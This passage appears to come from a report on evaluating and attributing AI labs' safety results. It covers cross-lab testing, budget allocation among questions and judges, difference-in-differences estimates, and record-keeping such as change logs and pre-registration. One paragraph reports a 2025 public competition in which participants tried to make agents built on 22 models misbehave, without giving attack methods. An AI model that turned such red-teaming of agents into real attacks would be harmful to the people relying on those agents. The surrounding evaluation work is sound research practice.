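Unlike a single tester, an exchange can reveal favouritism. Let g be the first lab's true lead over the second, and h the advantage that each lab's tests give its own models. The measured lead is g + h on the first lab's tests and g − h on the second's, so their average is g. If the first lab is 2 points ahead on its own tests and 6 points behind on the second lab's, it is really 2 points behind and h is 4. This works only if both labs use the same scale and favour themselves equally. Neither condition held in 2025, when OpenAI's replayed prompts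 probably worked against its own models.

A public competition in March and April 2025 came closer to blind testing. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how participants tried to make anonymous agents misbehave. The agents ran on 22 models from eight labs, and UK AISI and several of the labs sponsored the competition. Conditions were still unequal because o3 joined late, which may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it. Organisers could avoid this by entering all models at once, assigning attackers to them at random and replaying every successful attack on every model. They could also ask participants to guess each agent's developer, since guesses more accurate than chance would show that the test was not fully blind.

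Testing models with the same settings can be unfair, as happened with Anthropic's software. A tester could run each model twice, once with common software and once with the software its developer recommends, and report both results. OpenAI suggests standardising testing software further and sees a particular role for independent evaluators such as CAISI and UK AISI. These evaluators would still need each lab to agree to relax its filters.

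### Dividing a testing budget

Generalizability theory, which comes from research on educational and psychological tests, treats a score as one of many that other questions or judges could have produced. A tester first runs a small pilot with several questions, judges and wordings of the judge's instructions, and estimates how much variance each contributes. The tester can then calculate the error of a larger design before paying for it. With N questions, M judges, V wordings and R repeats of each judgement, and without the smaller interactions, the error variance of the average score is

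σ²(question)/N + σ²(judge)/M + σ²(wording)/V + σ²(repeat)/(N × M × V × R).

Suppose that the four variances are 400, 9, 1 and 100 squared points, and that the tester can afford 900 judgements.

| Questions | Judges | Wordings | Repeats | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.2 points |
| 300 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3.4 points |
| 100 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.7 points |
| 300 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.3 points |

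The best division depends on where the variance comes from. For the AILuminate safety test, where judges caused most of the error, Messing calculated that using fewer questions and more judges would cut the standard error by 9% at no extra cost. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, has an answer key, so it needs no judge. Questions accounted for about 80% of its error variance, so the best plan was to use every available question before varying the wording. Asking each question three times instead gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large.

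The important term for comparing labs is σ²(lab × judge)/M, the variance from judges who treat labs differently. A pilot can estimate it only if every judge scores models from every lab.

More testing cannot reduce the variation between training runs. If a study tests only one model per recipe and runs vary by 3.44 points, the best design in the table estimates the recipe's failure rate with an error of √(2.3² + 3.44²) ≈ 4.1 points. A perfect test would lower the error only to 3.4 points.

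Adding judges also does not correct mistakes that they all make. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils had learned. In a fully crossed analysis of models, prompts, rating tasks and transcripts, the choice of model and prompt explained only 15% of the error. Some of the rest must be noise in the measure of learning, which no judge could predict. But the models agreed with one another more than with human experts, and their unanimous verdicts alone matched pupils' learning less well. A panel of safety judges that shared a bias would likewise give precise but wrong scores, so the tester needs reliable human labels for at least a sample of answers.

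### Comparing a lab before and after a change

Outsiders who can't run experiments can use changes that labs make on known dates. Suppose that lab A gives its safety staff the power to delay releases, and that its failure rate on a test falls from 20% to 12% with the next model. Over the same period, the average at labs that made no such change falls from 18% to 15%. The difference-in-differences estimate of the effect is

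(12 − 20) − (15 − 18) = −5 points.

Comparing lab A with itself over time removes whatever was always different about it, and subtracting the other labs' improvement removes progress that all the labs shared.

The estimate is causal only if lab A, without the change, would have improved by the same 3 points as the other labs. This parallel-trends assumption cannot be observed directly, but it is doubtful when lab A had already been improving faster than the others over several earlier releases. The estimate can also mislead when a lab reforms its practices after an unusually bad model. Part of the bad result was chance, so the lab's next model would probably have done better anyway.

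Shared causes break the assumption when they affect labs unequally. Suppose a contractor serving all the labs corrects a mistake in its instructions at about the same time. If this lowers the failure rate by 4 points at lab A, its largest client, and by 1 point at the other labs, then 3 of the 5 points come from the correction rather than the safety staff.

Copying can hide a real effect. The other labs may hire lab A's staff, adopt its methods or train on its new model's outputs. If they receive a fraction λ of the benefit, then

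estimated effect = (1 − λ) × true effect.

With λ at 0.5, a true improvement of 5 points would be estimated as 2.5, and if every lab copied the reform in full, its estimated effect would be zero. An analyst can reduce this bias by choosing comparison labs with few links to lab A and by ending the comparison before the copying starts.

The estimate is also very noisy. With one model per lab before the change and one after, and k comparison labs, the standard error is σ√(2 + 2/k). If σ is 3.44 points and k is 5, the standard error is 5.3 points, and an effect would have to be about 15 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. Testing several models from each period would help. The analyst has to use the same version of the test on old and new models, which is impossible once a lab has withdrawn the old ones.

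### Records for later attribution

Many later comparisons depend on records that only the lab can make, and only at the time. Even an open release can lack some of them. When Chang and colleagues tried to repeat a DataDecide run, the saved models came without their training settings, which the researchers had to recover from Ai2's scripts. They confirmed that their starting weights and data order matched the original exactly, but they could not match the GPU type or the exact software versions. Ai2 had also evaluated each checkpoint only once, so there was no record of how much the evaluation itself varied.

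Storing checkpoints costs little compared with training. Madaan and colleagues saved 21 per run. At two bytes per weight, 21 checkpoints take up about 0.3 terabytes for a model with 7 billion weights and 42 terabytes for a model with a trillion. To resume training from a checkpoint, a lab must also save the state of the training algorithm, which can take up several times as much space.

A change log should record the date of every change to the data, rewards, filters, standing instructions and serving software, and who approved it. The log is much less useful when changes coincide, as they did in OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o. To separate three such changes, a lab could build four versions of the model, three with one change each and a fourth with all three. Each change is present in two versions and absent from two, so comparing the pairs gives its average effect, provided that the other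 two changes don't interact. Checking for interactions would take all eight combinations.

Researchers need usage figures to convert incident counts into rates. Labs may regard these figures as commercial secrets, but rough ones would be enough. A count of 20 incidents already has a random error of about 22% (1/√20), so rounding usage to the nearest 10% would add almost no further error. Monthly totals for each model and product, with agent hours reported separately from conversations, would support most comparisons, and a regulator could keep them confidential.

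Registering predictions in advance makes it harder to fit an explanation to a result afterwards. Before pretraining their larger models again, Chang and colleagues registered a prediction that a small rerun would stay within 1% of the original on eleven sets of unseen text, and said they would stop and find out why if it didn't. The largest difference was 4.7%. They trained a second small copy, found that it differed from their first by at least as much, and went ahead. Because they had registered the original rule, readers can see that part of this justification came after the result.

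A lab could do the same before it changes a reward. It would record which safety metrics it expects to rise or fall, and by how much, and give a dated copy to an outside body. If the model later failed, independent investigators of the kind METR has proposed could compare the lab's explanation with its recorded predictions.
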